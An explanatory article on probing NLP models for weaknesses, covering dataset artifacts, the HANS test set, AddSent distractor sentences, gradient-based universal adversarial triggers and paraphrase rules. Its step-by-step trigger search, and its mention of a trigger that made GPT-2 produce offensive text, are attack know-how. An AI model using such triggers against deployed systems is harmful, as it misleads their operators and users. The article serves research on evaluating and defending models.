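# Adversarial and behavioural probes for finding the limitations of NLP models

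## Why is accuracy on a test set not enough?

Adversarial and behavioural probes are inputs that researchers build to find out where a language model fails. They come from natural language processing (NLP), the part of computer science that deals with programs for reading and writing human language. In the standard, much simpler evaluation, developers collect a large set of examples with known answers, split it at random, train the model on one part, and count how often it is right on the rest. This held-out accuracy is useful, and researchers have long treated it as the main measure, but a model can do very well on held-out examples and still fail on simple sentences that those examples happen not to include.

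The early probes targeted models that did a single narrow task. Four of these tasks recur.

In sentiment analysis, a model labels a text as positive or negative. For example, it should label "This was a good flight" as positive. One common dataset, SST-2, has 67,000 training sentences from movie reviews. *GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018) combines it with eight other tasks into a benchmark, a shared set of tests on which researchers compare their models.

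The same benchmark includes duplicate-question detection, in which the model decides whether two questions from Quora mean the same thing. For example, "Is John a teacher?" and "Is John an accredited teacher?" have different meanings. The dataset, Quora Question Pairs (QQP), has 364,000 training pairs. A program that always answers "no" gets about 63% of the dataset's pairs right, because that share are not duplicates.

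In natural language inference (NLI), a model is given a premise and a hypothesis. It must label the pair "entailment" if the premise makes the hypothesis definitely true, "contradiction" if the premise makes it definitely false, and "neutral" if the hypothesis might be true. For example, "Two dogs are running through a field" entails "There are animals outdoors", contradicts "The pets are sitting on a couch", and is neutral towards "Some puppies are running to catch a stick." *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (2015) introduced SNLI, the first large NLI dataset. *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) followed with MultiNLI (MNLI), which has 433,000 examples from ten genres of written and spoken English.

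Reading comprehension is the fourth task. For *SQuAD*, Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) had crowdworkers write 107,785 questions about paragraphs from Wikipedia. Each answer is a span, a stretch of text that the model must pick out of the paragraph. In a paragraph about precipitation that "falls under gravity", the correct answer to "What causes precipitation to fall?" is the span "gravity". Models often get the span partly right, so the usual score is F1, which combines precision, the share of predicted words that belong to the correct answer, with recall, the share of the correct answer's words that the model found. The answer "under gravity" has a precision of 1/2 and a recall of 1, so its F1 is 2 × (1/2 × 1) / (1/2 + 1), or about 67%.

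### What a high score can hide

*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) argues that held-out accuracy often overestimates a model's performance because the held-out examples are incomplete and share the training data's biases, and because the results are reduced to a single figure. Natural language inference (NLI) is a good example of all three problems.

Crowdworkers wrote the hypotheses in SNLI. Each worker got an image caption as the premise and had to write one sentence that it entails, one that it contradicts and one that is neutral. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) found in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* that the workers often used the same strategies. To contradict a caption, they used words like "nobody" and "never", or described someone sleeping, which contradicts almost any activity. For a neutral sentence, they added a purpose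 or a cause. For an entailment, they used more general words, such as "animal" for "dog", as an example in their guidelines also did. The researchers then trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses without the premises, which should not have been enough to predict the labels. It picked the right label for 67% of the SNLI test set and about 53% of MNLI, where always guessing the most common label gets about 35%.

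A pattern like this, which happens to predict the label without the skill the task should require, is called a dataset artifact. A model that relies on it has learned a shortcut, a rule that works on the test set but fails elsewhere. Hewitt, in *Model Analysis and Explanation*, a Stanford lecture, describes this as learning the dataset and not the task. In a toy example from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to tell stars from moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did well on new images with the same layout but dropped to random guessing when the shapes were moved, because it had learned where they were and not what they looked like. Testing on images from the same source can't show whether the network learned position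 or shape, since both rules give the right answer on every image.

*Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports that classifiers that never see the premise also do well on NLI data written by language models, so artifacts are not limited to crowdsourced data. Newer multiple-choice benchmarks have a similar problem. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025), a model reached 51% on MMMU Pro, a set of questions about images with ten options each, without seeing the image or the question.

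Still, a good score from the answer options alone is primarily evidence about the dataset, because a model that also sees the question may not use the same cues. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) argues that such a score can reflect a legitimate ability, so it doesn't by itself show a flaw in the model or the dataset.

Gururangan and colleagues got a clearer picture of what models do by splitting the test sets into examples that their premise-blind classifier had got right, which they called Easy, and examples it had got wrong, which they called Hard. They then ran three full NLI models on each part. The best of the three scored 86.5% on SNLI as a whole, but 93.4% on the Easy examples and 72.7% on the Hard ones. Some of that gap may exist because the Hard examples really are harder, but the overall score hides it whatever the cause. Averages hide similar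 differences on SQuAD. The first model that Rajpurkar and colleagues built for it had an overall F1 of 51.0%, but its scores ranged from 31.2% on questions whose answer is a verb phrase to 72.1% on those whose answer is a date.

Failures on rare constructions are harder to spot because they barely affect average accuracy. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, searched the MNLI training set of roughly 393,000 examples for pairs in which every word of the hypothesis also occurs in the premise. The premise entails the hypothesis in 2,158 of these pairs and does not in only 261. If the test set of 20,000 has the same proportions, it contains about 13 of the non-entailed pairs, and a model that gets all of them wrong loses less than a tenth of a percentage point.

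### Searching for an input that breaks the model

One response is to take ordinary test examples and look for a change that makes the model give a wrong answer. A controlled change, such as a typo, a swapped name or an extra sentence, is called a perturbation. It is label-preserving if the correct answer stays the same. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered or written so that the model gets it wrong.

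The search method depends on how much access the searcher has to the model. With white-box access, the searcher can look inside the model and use its gradients, which show how a small change to the input would shift the output. *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (Wallace, Feng and colleagues, 2019) used gradients to find short phrases that make a model fail on many inputs. With black-box access, the searcher can only feed inputs in and read outputs.

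Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, ran one of the first searches of this kind on language models, and they did it without gradients. Their main method, AddSent, puts one sentence at the end of a SQuAD paragraph. The sentence has to look like an answer to the question without being one. AddSent makes it in four steps:

1. It changes the question so that it is about something else, with antonyms for nouns and adjectives and similar words for names and numbers. "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?" becomes "What NBC division handles foreign television distribution?"
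2. It takes a fake answer of the same type as the real one from a fixed list, in this case "Central Park".
3. It joins the two into a statement, using about fifty grammar rules: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
4. Five crowdworkers each repair the sentence, and three others throw out any version that is ungrammatical or contradicts the correct answer. The program tries the surviving versions on the model and keeps the one that produces the worst answer.

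In their best-known example, they asked a model which quarterback was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII, given a paragraph stating that John Elway won that game at age 38. The model answered correctly. After they added the sentence "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV" to the paragraph, the model answered "Jeff Dean".

The scoring is a small change to the usual formula. For a model f and a test set D of paragraphs p, questions q and answers a, the ordinary score is

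Acc(f) = (1/|D|) Σ v((p, q, a), f)

where v is the F1 of the model's answer. The adversarial score is

Adv(f) = (1/|D|) Σ v(A(p, q, a, f), f)

where A is the procedure that alters the example. A can depend on f, which is what makes it a search.

Jia and Liang tested sixteen published models on 1,000 examples. The average F1 fell from 75.4% on the original examples to 36.4% on the altered ones, where no model scored above 47%. Potts (2020), in *Adversarial testing*, used their scores to show that the ranking also changed. The model that came first on the original examples came fifth on the altered ones, and the seventh came first.

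To check whether the altered paragraphs were just confusing, Jia and Liang also tested people on them, and human F1 fell from 92.6% to 79.5%. Much of that drop comes from the procedure, because AddSent keeps the worst of up to five attempts and people make occasional mistakes. When each paragraph had one randomly chosen sentence added instead, people scored 89.2%. In the four models that the researchers studied closely, 96.6% of the new errors were spans from the added sentence, so it was mostly the sentence itself that misled the models.

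The error is also the reverse of the one researchers knew from image recognition, where models are too sensitive and a change to the pixels too small for a person to see can flip their answer. The SQuAD models were too stable, treating a sentence about a different game and player as if it answered the question because it had the right sort of words.

As Bowman (2021) pointed out in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, these models predate the pretraining of language models on large amounts of text, and later models did much better on the same data. The 2017 scores are out of date, but the method is still in use.

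### Writing the test first

McCoy and colleagues went about it the other way round. They started with a guess about which shortcuts an NLI model would learn from data like MNLI, and then wrote sentences on which those shortcuts give the wrong answer. The result is a test set called HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems). It covers three rules of thumb:

- Lexical overlap: a premise entails any hypothesis made up of its words. By this rule "The doctor was paid by the actor" entails "The doctor paid the actor".
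- Subsequence: a premise entails any unbroken run of its words. By this rule "The doctor near the actor danced" entails "The actor danced".
- Constituent: a premise entails any complete phrase or clause inside it. By this rule "If the artist slept, the actor ran" entails "The artist slept".

Each rule is a special case of the one before it. All three often give the right answer, so a model might learn them.

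The sentences come from templates, which are patterns with slots for nouns, verbs and prepositions. For each rule, the researchers wrote five templates where the rule gives the right answer and five where it does not, and generated 1,000 examples from each template, 30,000 in all. They chose the vocabulary so that every sentence was plausible. Otherwise, a model could reject "The book read the student" without looking at the premise. HANS has only two labels, entailment and non-entailment, so random guessing gets 50%.

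They tested four models, all trained on MNLI. DA ignores word order, ESIM processes words in sequence, and SPINN uses a parse tree. BERT, a pretrained model from Google, was the strongest of the four on MNLI. The table gives their accuracy in per cent.

| Model | MNLI test set | Overlap, rule right | Subsequence, rule right | Constituent, rule right | Overlap, rule wrong | Subsequence, rule wrong | Constituent, rule wrong |
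|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DA | 72 | 99 | 100 | 97 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| ESIM | 77 | 98 | 100 | 99 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| SPINN | 67 | 96 | 96 | 93 | 2 | 6 | 11 |
| BERT | 84 | 95 | 99 | 98 | 16 | 4 | 16 |

A program that always answered "entailment" would score 100 in the three "rule right" columns and 0 in the last three, and these models come close. People don't show that pattern. Crowdworkers scored only 76% overall on HANS, but they did about equally well on both labels, and three linguists averaged 97%. The result for BERT was similar when *UNMASK* (2026) trained the same kind of model again. That model scored 84.6% on MNLI and 9.5% on the overlap sentences where the rule fails, although the second figure had a spread of nearly ten points either way.

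### Two kinds of probe

In both experiments, the researchers decided what a sound model should do before looking at what the model did. Jia and Liang expected the answer to stay the same when an irrelevant sentence was added to the paragraph. McCoy and colleagues expected the label that follows from the template's grammar. Without such an expectation, an output can't be called an error. If the expectation is wrong, the judgement of the output is wrong too, which is why Jia and Liang checked 100 of one model's failures by hand. In one of them, the added sentence could pass for a real answer.

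An adversarial search chooses inputs based on the model it is testing, so the score depends on how thorough the search is. The sixteen SQuAD models average 46.6% with one random added sentence and 36.4% with the sentence that lowers their score most. Jia and Liang also tried a less restricted search, AddAny, which strings together any ten words that lower the model's score and needs access to the probabilities the model gives to its answers. It took four models down to 6.7%, mostly with gibberish. Such a search can find failures that nobody would have thought to test for, but its score is weak evidence of how often a model goes wrong on ordinary text.

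A test written in advance gives every model the same inputs, and each failure comes with a description. For example, BERT got 39% of the HANS overlap sentences right when they relied on a conjunction ("The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists" does not entail "The presidents saw the tourists"), and none when the hypothesis swapped the subject and object. But such a test can only find failures its author thought of, and HANS can only detect the three rules it was written for. CheckList, which Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in *Beyond Accuracy*, addresses this by prompting testers to work through a list of language abilities.

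Adversarial and behavioural probes can each support the claim that a model errs on a certain type of input. Finding out why the model gave a particular answer to a single input requires a different tool, a local explanation.

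## How can one short phrase break a model on many inputs?

With AddSent, Jia and Liang had to write a new sentence for every paragraph. Wallace and colleagues looked for a universal trigger, a short sequence of tokens that pushes a model towards a chosen output when added to any input from a dataset. (Tokens are the words, pieces of words or single characters that a model reads.) Whoever has the trigger can use it without access to the model and can pass it on to others, which makes it a security problem. It is also useful for analysis, because a phrase that works on hundreds of different inputs must exploit something the model does quite generally, whereas a sentence tailored to one paragraph may exploit a quirk of that paragraph.

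The phrase is called "universal" because the same words go in front of every input, though they may still fail to break the model on many of them.

### What the search minimises

Let f be the model, t an input, ỹ the label the attacker wants and t_adv the trigger. The loss L(ỹ, f(t_adv; t)) is a number that is small when the model, given the trigger followed by the input, assigns a high probability to ỹ. For a classifier it is −log p(ỹ). Wallace and colleagues look for the trigger

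t_adv* = argmin E_{t∼T} [ L(ỹ, f(t_adv; t)) ]

where the minimum is over all token sequences of a fixed length and E is the average over inputs t from the distribution T. If the inputs are positive film reviews and ỹ is "negative", a low value means that the model calls positive reviews negative once the trigger is in front of them.

The search for a trigger phrase lowers a loss, as ordinary training does, but it changes the words of the phrase instead of the model's weights. It uses gradients, so it needs white-box access. Wallace and colleagues searched on one part of each dataset and measured the result on another, so their figures are for inputs that were not used to find the trigger.

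### The search, step by step

1. Choose a length, for example three words, start with "the the the", and put this in front of every example in a batch.
2. Run the model and compute the loss for the target label. Then compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the embedding of each trigger token, averaged over the batch. An embedding is the list of numbers by which the model represents a token.
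3. For each position i in the trigger, score every token in the vocabulary by (e′ − e_i) · ∇L, where e′ is the embedding of the new token, e_i that of the current one, and ∇L the averaged gradient at that position. The score estimates how much the loss would change after the swap, so the lowest score is the best.
4. Keep the best few candidates (20 for sentiment analysis, 40 for SNLI), put each one into the trigger, run the model again and measure the true loss on the batch.
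5. Keep the candidate with the lowest true loss, go on to the next position, and repeat with new batches until the trigger stops improving.

The steps above keep only the best partial trigger at each position. For SQuAD, the researchers kept the five best. This procedure, called beam search, helped a lot on SQuAD but made little difference for classification.

To illustrate one step with invented numbers, suppose that embeddings have two dimensions (real ones have hundreds) and that the first position holds "the", whose embedding is (1, 1). The average loss is 2.3, as it would be if the model gave "negative" a probability of 10% on each positive review. The averaged gradient is (0.5, −0.2), so the loss should fall if the first coordinate goes down or the second goes up. The search compares three other words and keeps the best two.

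| Candidate | Embedding | Difference from "the" | Estimated change in loss | Estimated loss | True loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| copper | (−1, 2) | (−2, 1) | −2 × 0.5 + 1 × (−0.2) = −1.2 | 1.1 | 1.9 |
| Tuesday | (0, 3) | (−1, 2) | −1 × 0.5 + 2 × (−0.2) = −0.9 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| window | (2, 0) | (1, −1) | 1 × 0.5 + (−1) × (−0.2) = +0.7 | 3.0 | not measured |

The search drops "window" without running the model on it. "Copper" has a better estimate than "Tuesday", but "Tuesday" has the lower true loss, so it replaces "the". The probability of "negative" is now about 30%. The fourth step matters because the estimates can be off, as they were here. The gradient gives the slope of the loss at "the", and the slope may be different at the two candidates, which are some distance away.

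### Why estimate at all?

An attacker can follow the gradient directly in an image, by making each pixel slightly lighter or darker, but not in text. There is no word one hundredth of the way from "the" to "copper", so every change has to replace one word with another.

With a vocabulary of 30,000 words and three positions, measuring the loss for every possible swap would take 90,000 runs of the model on the whole batch for one round of the search. *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) introduced the shortcut that Wallace and colleagues built on. It treats a swap as a direction in the input space and uses the gradient to estimate the change in loss along it. One forward and one backward run through the model give an estimate for every possible swap, after some multiplication and addition that takes little compute. With 20 candidates per position, the attacker then needs to measure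 the true loss for only 60 of the 90,000 swaps.

HotFlip altered one input at a time, mostly by changing letters. In one example, changing the last letter of "mood" to "P" switched a news classifier's label for a story about the Soweto township from "World" (57% confidence) to "Sci/Tech" (95% confidence). Swapping whole words was harder. When Ebrahimi and colleagues allowed only near-synonyms of the same part of speech, they could alter just 2% of the correctly classified film reviews. A universal trigger avoids this difficulty because it adds new words without changing the original ones.

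Another solution is to take a small step along the gradient, as with an image, and then move to the nearest real word. Wallace and colleagues also tried this and found that it took longer to converge. Arockiaraj, Feng and colleagues (2026) later compared the two methods in *Universal Adversarial Triggers*. A trigger from the nearest-word method left a sentiment classifier with 68% accuracy on positive reviews, while one from the linear estimate left it with 9%.

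### Film reviews and one-word triggers

Wallace and colleagues first attacked a sentiment classifier built on an LSTM, a network that processes a sentence one word at a time. They barred the search from using words on a list of sentiment terms, because otherwise it could return a word like "amazing" for negative reviews. For positive reviews, the search found "zoning tapping fiennes". Adding these three words to the start of each review cut accuracy from 86.2% to 29.1%. For negative reviews, it found "comedy comedy blutarsky", which cut accuracy from 86.6% to 23.6%.

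Longer triggers did more damage, with one word cutting accuracy on positive reviews to 46% and ten words cutting it to 13%. A second classifier used ELMo, a pretrained network that gives a word a different embedding in each context, so there was no fixed list of word embeddings to search. The researchers searched over characters instead and found that the four-character string "u^{b" cut accuracy on positive reviews from 89.1% to 51.5%.

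Pretraining on large amounts of text didn't remove the weakness. In *Why do universal adversarial attacks work on large language models?*, Subhash, Bialas and colleagues (2023) ran the search on DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, and found five tokens that cut its accuracy on positive reviews from 89.2% to 2.4%. In *FlipJev*, Liu, Wang and Xiao (2026) attacked a current commercial model that returns decisions instead of text. One short suffix per dataset flipped its decisions on 43% of unseen documents.

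For SNLI, Wallace and colleagues added a single word to the start of the hypothesis. They searched for the word using the averaged gradients of two models, ESIM and DA. Adding "nobody" lowered ESIM's accuracy on entailment examples from 89.49% to 0.03% and DA's from 89.46% to 0.15%, with DA labelling 99.43% of the examples "contradiction". The accuracy of a third model, a version of DA with ELMo embeddings, fell from 90.88% to 0.50% even though the search didn't use its gradients.

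On entailment examples, much simpler methods than the gradient search also cause large drops in accuracy. In *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification*, Song, Yu and colleagues (2020) generated 256 random five-word sequences and kept the most damaging one. Without using gradients, this reduced ESIM's accuracy to 0.00% on entailment examples and 3.45% on neutral ones. Arockiaraj and colleagues chose the word "spaghetti" by hand, and accuracy on entailment fell from 91% to 20%, though adding such a word might also change the correct label. The gradient does matter for sentiment. The best random five-word sequence left 47.2% accuracy on positive reviews, while five words from the search of Wallace and colleagues left 10.7%.

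### Choosing the answer to a question

In reading comprehension, the attacker can aim for a particular answer. Wallace and colleagues chose a target answer for each type of question, then searched for words to put around it to form the trigger. They placed the trigger in front of the SQuAD paragraph. For "who" questions, the target was "donald trump" and the trigger was "how ] ] there donald trump ; who who did".

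They counted an attack as a success only if the model's answer matched the target exactly, so the success rate is the share of all questions of that type for which the model gives the target answer. As a baseline, they inserted the target answer alone. The search used only BiDAF, a fairly simple model. The other three models in the table are QANet, which has a different architecture, and two versions of BiDAF, one with ELMo embeddings and one that processes words as characters. The figures are success rates in per cent, with the baseline in brackets.

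| Question | Number | Target answer | BiDAF | QANet | BiDAF with ELMo | BiDAF with characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Why | 155 | a violent phrase | 31.6 (0.6) | 14.2 (3.2) | 49.7 (12.9) | 20.6 (0.0) |
| Who | 1,109 | donald trump | 48.3 (13.8) | 21.9 (14.5) | 4.2 (1.0) | 15.4 (10.4) |
| When | 713 | january 2014 | 44.0 (28.6) | 20.8 (19.2) | 31.4 (26.5) | 18.0 (7.7) |
| Where | 478 | new york | 46.7 (16.9) | 9.4 (5.4) | 5.9 (0.6) | 9.4 (0.2) |

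The words around the answer make a large difference on BiDAF but matter less on the other models. QANet gives the "when" trigger's target answer 20.8% of the time, but "january 2014" alone produces that answer 19.2% of the time, so almost none of the trigger's success there comes from the search for surrounding words. The "why" trigger transfers best and succeeds more often on the ELMo version of BiDAF than on BiDAF itself, although it was tested on a small sample of 155 questions.

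To make the triggers less specific to one network, the researchers also searched with two copies of BiDAF trained from different random seeds. Success rose from 15.4% to 33.5% for "who" questions on the character version, and from 5.9% to 30.7% for "where" questions on the ELMo version. But a few other results got worse, including the "when" trigger on the ELMo version. Deleting tokens from a trigger always weakened it on BiDAF but sometimes strengthened it on other models. A shortened "why" trigger reached 72.9% success on the ELMo version, though the researchers had to query that model to find which tokens to delete.

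The method also works on models that write text, such as GPT-2. The search found a short sequence that made GPT-2 produce offensive text whatever the user had written. The sequence also worked on a larger version of the model.

Subhash and colleagues suggested a geometric reason for this last result. They reduced many sentences to one point each by averaging GPT-2's internal representations, and found that the trigger lay close to the kind of text it was meant to elicit. However, triggers about vaccination and a flat Earth also lay close to sentences that took the opposite side, and the model sometimes argued for that side. These measurements seem to reflect a trigger's topic better than its effect.

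### What the triggers revealed about SNLI

"Nobody" is one of the words that Gururangan and colleagues had found in contradictions written by crowdworkers. To see whether this was a coincidence, Wallace and colleagues ranked all the hypothesis words in SNLI by their pointwise mutual information (PMI) with each label:

PMI(word, class) = log [ p(word, class) / ( p(word) p(class) ) ]

Here p(word, class) is the probability that the word and the label occur together, and p(word) p(class) is what that probability would be if they were unrelated. Suppose one hypothesis in 1,000 contains "nobody" and a third of all examples are contradictions. If the two were unrelated, one example in 3,000 would have both. If every hypothesis with "nobody" is a contradiction, one in 1,000 has both. The ratio is then 3, and the PMI is log 3, or about 1.1. A word unrelated to the label has a PMI of 0. The researchers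 added 100 to each count so that very rare words would not rank highest by chance.

"Nobody" has the highest pointwise mutual information (PMI) with "contradiction" of all the words in the dataset. The ten triggers listed for that label, which include "sleeping", "cats" and "zombies", all rank in the top 3% by PMI. Eight of the ten triggers for "neutral", including "vacation" and "winning", rank in the top 2% for that label. The triggers for "entailment" follow the PMI ranking much less closely. "Least" and "near" rank close to the top, but "conspicuous" is only at the 22nd percentile.

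A high rank doesn't prove that the association makes the trigger work, so the researchers also chose words with a high PMI for "contradiction", without any gradient search, and put them in front of entailment hypotheses. DA's accuracy fell to 2.26% with "no", 1.45% with "tv" and 3.77% with "naked". Anyone with the training data could have found these triggers by counting words. Together with the random sequences of Song and colleagues, these results are strong evidence that the models respond to individual hypothesis words, as one would expect from the dataset's artifacts.

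Accuracy fell much less on contradiction examples. The five best single-word triggers lowered ESIM's accuracy on them by 8 percentage points on average, and DA's by 18. Wallace and colleagues suspect this is related to the lexical overlap shortcut from HANS, which favours "entailment". A trigger is the same for every example, so it can't raise the overlap with a particular premise.

The overlap account can explain why the triggers rarely produce the label "entailment", but contradictions can also be turned into "neutral". On DA, the triggers raised the share of contradictions labelled "neutral" from 10% to between 29% and 36%, while the share labelled "entailment" fell. The overlap account doesn't explain why the triggers don't turn more contradictions into "neutral". Contradictions are also less resistant to longer triggers. When Song and colleagues ran the same search with more words, ESIM's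 accuracy on contradictions fell from 79.8% to 47.2% with three words and to 13.4% with five.

### What the triggers revealed about SQuAD

Some of the SQuAD triggers also seem to work by association. The "why" trigger contains "because", and answers to "why" questions often follow that word. To check this, Wallace and colleagues adapted the PMI ranking by counting which words occur within four tokens of the correct answer for each type of question. "Because" ranked first among words before answers to "why" questions. But "how", which is in the "who" trigger, never occurs in the four tokens before the answer to a "who" question.

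They then built triggers from the ten highest-ranking words for each question type, tried twenty random combinations, and kept the best. On BiDAF, these triggers reached 25.5% for "who" questions (compared with 13.8% from inserting the answer alone), 29.1% for "when" (28.6%), 19.9% for "where" (16.9%) and 0.0% for "why" (0.6%). Word association alone therefore explains only a small part of the effect, unlike in SNLI.

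Word order also mattered. When the researchers shuffled the words around the target answer, the success rate of the "why" trigger from the two-model search dropped from 31.6% to an average of 1.7%. Triggers for the other three question types dropped less, and their best shuffles came close to the original. Changing the target answer had little effect. With "los angeles" in place of "new york" and the rest of the trigger unchanged, the success rate was 49.2%, slightly higher than before.

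Wallace and colleagues got their clearest result by cutting every question in the development set down to its question word, so that "When was the battle?" became "When?". Earlier research had found that SQuAD models often give the same answer to the shortened question as to the full one. With the triggers added, BiDAF gave the target answer to 100% of the "who", "when" and "where" questions and 96.0% of the "why" questions.

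A one-word question has no single correct answer, so these aren't errors in the usual sense, but they show how the trigger works. The model picks a span of the right type, such as a person for "who", and it picks the one in the trigger over every other person in the paragraph. The other words in a full question sometimes lead it back to the correct span, about half the time for "who" questions. The added sentence in the Jeff Dean example also offered an answer of the right type, but it had to resemble the question, which the triggers don't.

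### Rules that leave the meaning alone

A trigger such as "zoning tapping fiennes" reveals a weakness, but no reviewer would write it. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Rules for Debugging NLP Models*, had already looked for errors that ordinary users might run into. They searched for semantically equivalent adversarial rules (SEARs), which are replacement rules, such as "change *movie* to *film*", that keep a sentence's meaning but change the model's output on many examples. The search is black-box and has four stages.

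First, it generates paraphrases of each input by translating the sentence into Portuguese and French and back into English. It scores each paraphrase x′ of a sentence x by

S(x, x′) = min( 1, P(x′ | x) / P(x | x) )

where P(x′ | x) is the probability of getting x′ back from the translation and P(x | x) is the probability of getting the original. The division is necessary because a sentence with many good paraphrases spreads its probability over all of them, which makes each one look worse than it is. Crowdworkers' judgements supplied the threshold above which two sentences count as equivalent. The program tries the paraphrases on the model until the answer changes.

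Next, it turns each successful paraphrase into candidate rules. If "What color is it?" and "Which color is it?" get different answers, the rule could be "What → Which", "What color → Which color" or, more generally, "What + noun → Which + noun". The program drops rules that often spoil a sentence. It drops "What → Which" because that rule also turns "What is he doing?" into "Which is he doing?".

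In the third stage, it selects a small set R of rules that maximises

Σ_x max_{r∈R} S(x, r(x)) · SEA(x, r(x))

where r(x) is the sentence after applying rule r, and SEA is 1 if r(x) means the same as x but gets a different answer, and 0 otherwise. Because each sentence counts only once, a rule that breaks the same examples as an earlier one adds nothing. Finding the best set exactly is too slow, but adding the most useful rule at each step gets at least 63% of the best possible total.

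Finally, a person reads the selected rules and rejects those that change the meaning.

Ribeiro and colleagues tested three kinds of model and measured the share of originally correct answers that became wrong. For BiDAF on SQuAD, replacing "?" with "??" broke 3% of them. The answer to "How long is the Rhine?", for example, changed from "1,230 km" to "more than 1,050,000". Contracting "What is" to "What's" broke about 2%. For a model that answers questions about images, changing "color" to "colour" broke 2.2%, and changing "What" before a noun to "Which" broke 3.9%. For a sentiment classifier, changing "is" to "was" flipped 4% of correct predictions, including the one for "Ray Charles is legendary", which went from positive to negative.

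Some of these failures have an obvious cause. The image model's training questions never began with "Which", and the researchers attributed the trouble with "colour" to American spelling in the data. Developers can usually learn more from such a rule than from a trigger, because the rule describes the failure in a form that anyone can read and check.

Each rule breaks far fewer predictions than a trigger does, but several rules together break more. Ribeiro and colleagues asked 26 people with graduate training in machine learning or NLP to find up to ten rules of their own for each task, and then to judge 20 that the program had found. The experts' own rules broke 3.0% of the correct answers on image questions and 3.3% on sentiment. The rules they accepted from the program, also up to ten, broke 14.2% and 10.9%. Judging rules also took less time than inventing them, 10 minutes compared with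 17 for the image questions.

The human check filters out many rules. On average, the experts accepted 17 of the 20 sentiment rules but fewer than 9 of the 20 for image questions. One rejected rule replaced "on" with "in", which improves "What is on the background?" but turns "What is on?" into "What is in?". The paraphrase score rates changes like this too highly. People and the program also find different errors. Crowdworkers given ten attempts to reword an image question so that the answer changed succeeded about as often as the program (34% and 36%), but in a third of the cases only one of the two succeeded. People tended to restructure the whole sentence, whereas the program made small edits. Letting people choose among the program's five best paraphrases worked best, succeeding for 45% of the image questions.

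A SEAR exposes oversensitivity, whereas a trigger on SNLI or SQuAD shows that a model puts too much weight on particular words or on an answer of the right type. A model could therefore be robust to SEARs but not to triggers, or the reverse.

### What does fluency cost?

Several groups have tried to make the trigger phrase read more like ordinary language while still using the same phrase for all inputs. This is partly for security reasons, because gibberish is easy to filter out. Song and colleagues noted that the words in "zoning tapping fiennes" occur an average of 14 times each in the sentiment training data, compared with 6,700 for the words of a normal input. A fluent trigger is also better evidence of how a model might fail in normal use.

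Song and colleagues used a text generator that turns a list of random numbers into a short phrase. Their search adjusts the numbers to increase the classifier's loss but keeps them close to their starting values so that the phrase stays readable. They ran the search from 256 starting points and picked the phrase with the best balance between low classifier accuracy and fluency, as measured by GPT-2. The table gives the classifier's accuracy in per cent, first with triggers they found using the older method of Wallace and colleagues, then with the fluent phrases.

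| Examples | No trigger | Three words | Five words | Eight words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive reviews | 89.0 | 18.9 / 43.0 | 10.7 / 25.9 | 15.5 / 27.0 |
| Negative reviews | 82.6 | 9.1 / 20.0 | 5.3 / 17.1 | 2.9 / 8.6 |
| SNLI entailment | 89.8 | 0.0 / 0.1 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 |
| SNLI neutral | 86.5 | 0.1 / 2.5 | 0.0 / 2.3 | 0.0 / 3.3 |
| SNLI contradiction | 79.8 | 47.2 / 54.6 | 13.4 / 40.1 | 23.0 / 26.8 |

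On entailment examples, fluent phrases such as "he was jailed" work as well as less fluent ones. On the reviews, fluent phrases reduce accuracy by 6 to 24 percentage points less. Even so, "combined energy efficiency", which has no bearing on whether a film is good, lowers accuracy on negative reviews to 20%. Some phrases made for an LSTM also work on BERT, reducing its accuracy by 51 points on negative reviews and 14 on positive ones.

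The new triggers read more naturally than the older ones, but less naturally than real text. In pairwise comparisons, raters favoured the new trigger 78% of the time. When raters saw a whole text containing a new trigger, they called the text natural 44% of the time, compared with 23% for the older triggers and 83% for real text. For example, "the accident forced the empty windows shut down" is roughly grammatical, but it would be odd at the start of a film review.

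It isn't clear that a fluent phrase has to be weaker. Among the 256 candidates for one of the attacks, Song and colleagues found almost no correlation between fluency and success (−0.08), and some phrases did well on both. The cost may come mainly from restricting the search to what the generator can write. Xu and Wang (2024), in *LinkPrompt*, even report a gain. They kept the gradient search over words and added a second term to the loss:

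L = L_adv + α L_sem

The first term rewards wrong predictions, the second rewards trigger words that are likely to follow one another, and α sets the balance between them. They ran the search on RoBERTa-large, a larger relative of BERT, using general text, then tested the triggers on versions of the model that they had adapted to six classification tasks. They measured the share of correctly classified examples whose predicted label changed. Triggers found with the second term were more natural and more successful than those found without it (α = 0).

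This doesn't directly contradict the table, because Xu and Wang searched on one model and attacked another. The trigger with the lowest loss in the search was not necessarily the best one for the attack, and a preference for fluent sequences could have helped the trigger transfer.

Arockiaraj and colleagues got mixed results with a similar approach. They used Wallace and colleagues' search to generate 100 candidates for each position, kept only those that fit a common part-of-speech pattern such as adverb, adjective, noun, and added GPT-2's measure of fluency to the loss. Accuracy fell to 4% on positive reviews, compared with 9% for the original search, and to 12% on negative reviews, where the original search did slightly better at 9%.

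But they allowed sentiment words, which Wallace and colleagues had excluded, and the trigger for positive reviews was "irredeemably disgusting garbage". Putting "bad bad bad" in front of the reviews had already lowered accuracy to 38%. We would expect a classifier to call such a text negative, so the comparison shows little about how much requiring fluency weakens a trigger made of neutral words.

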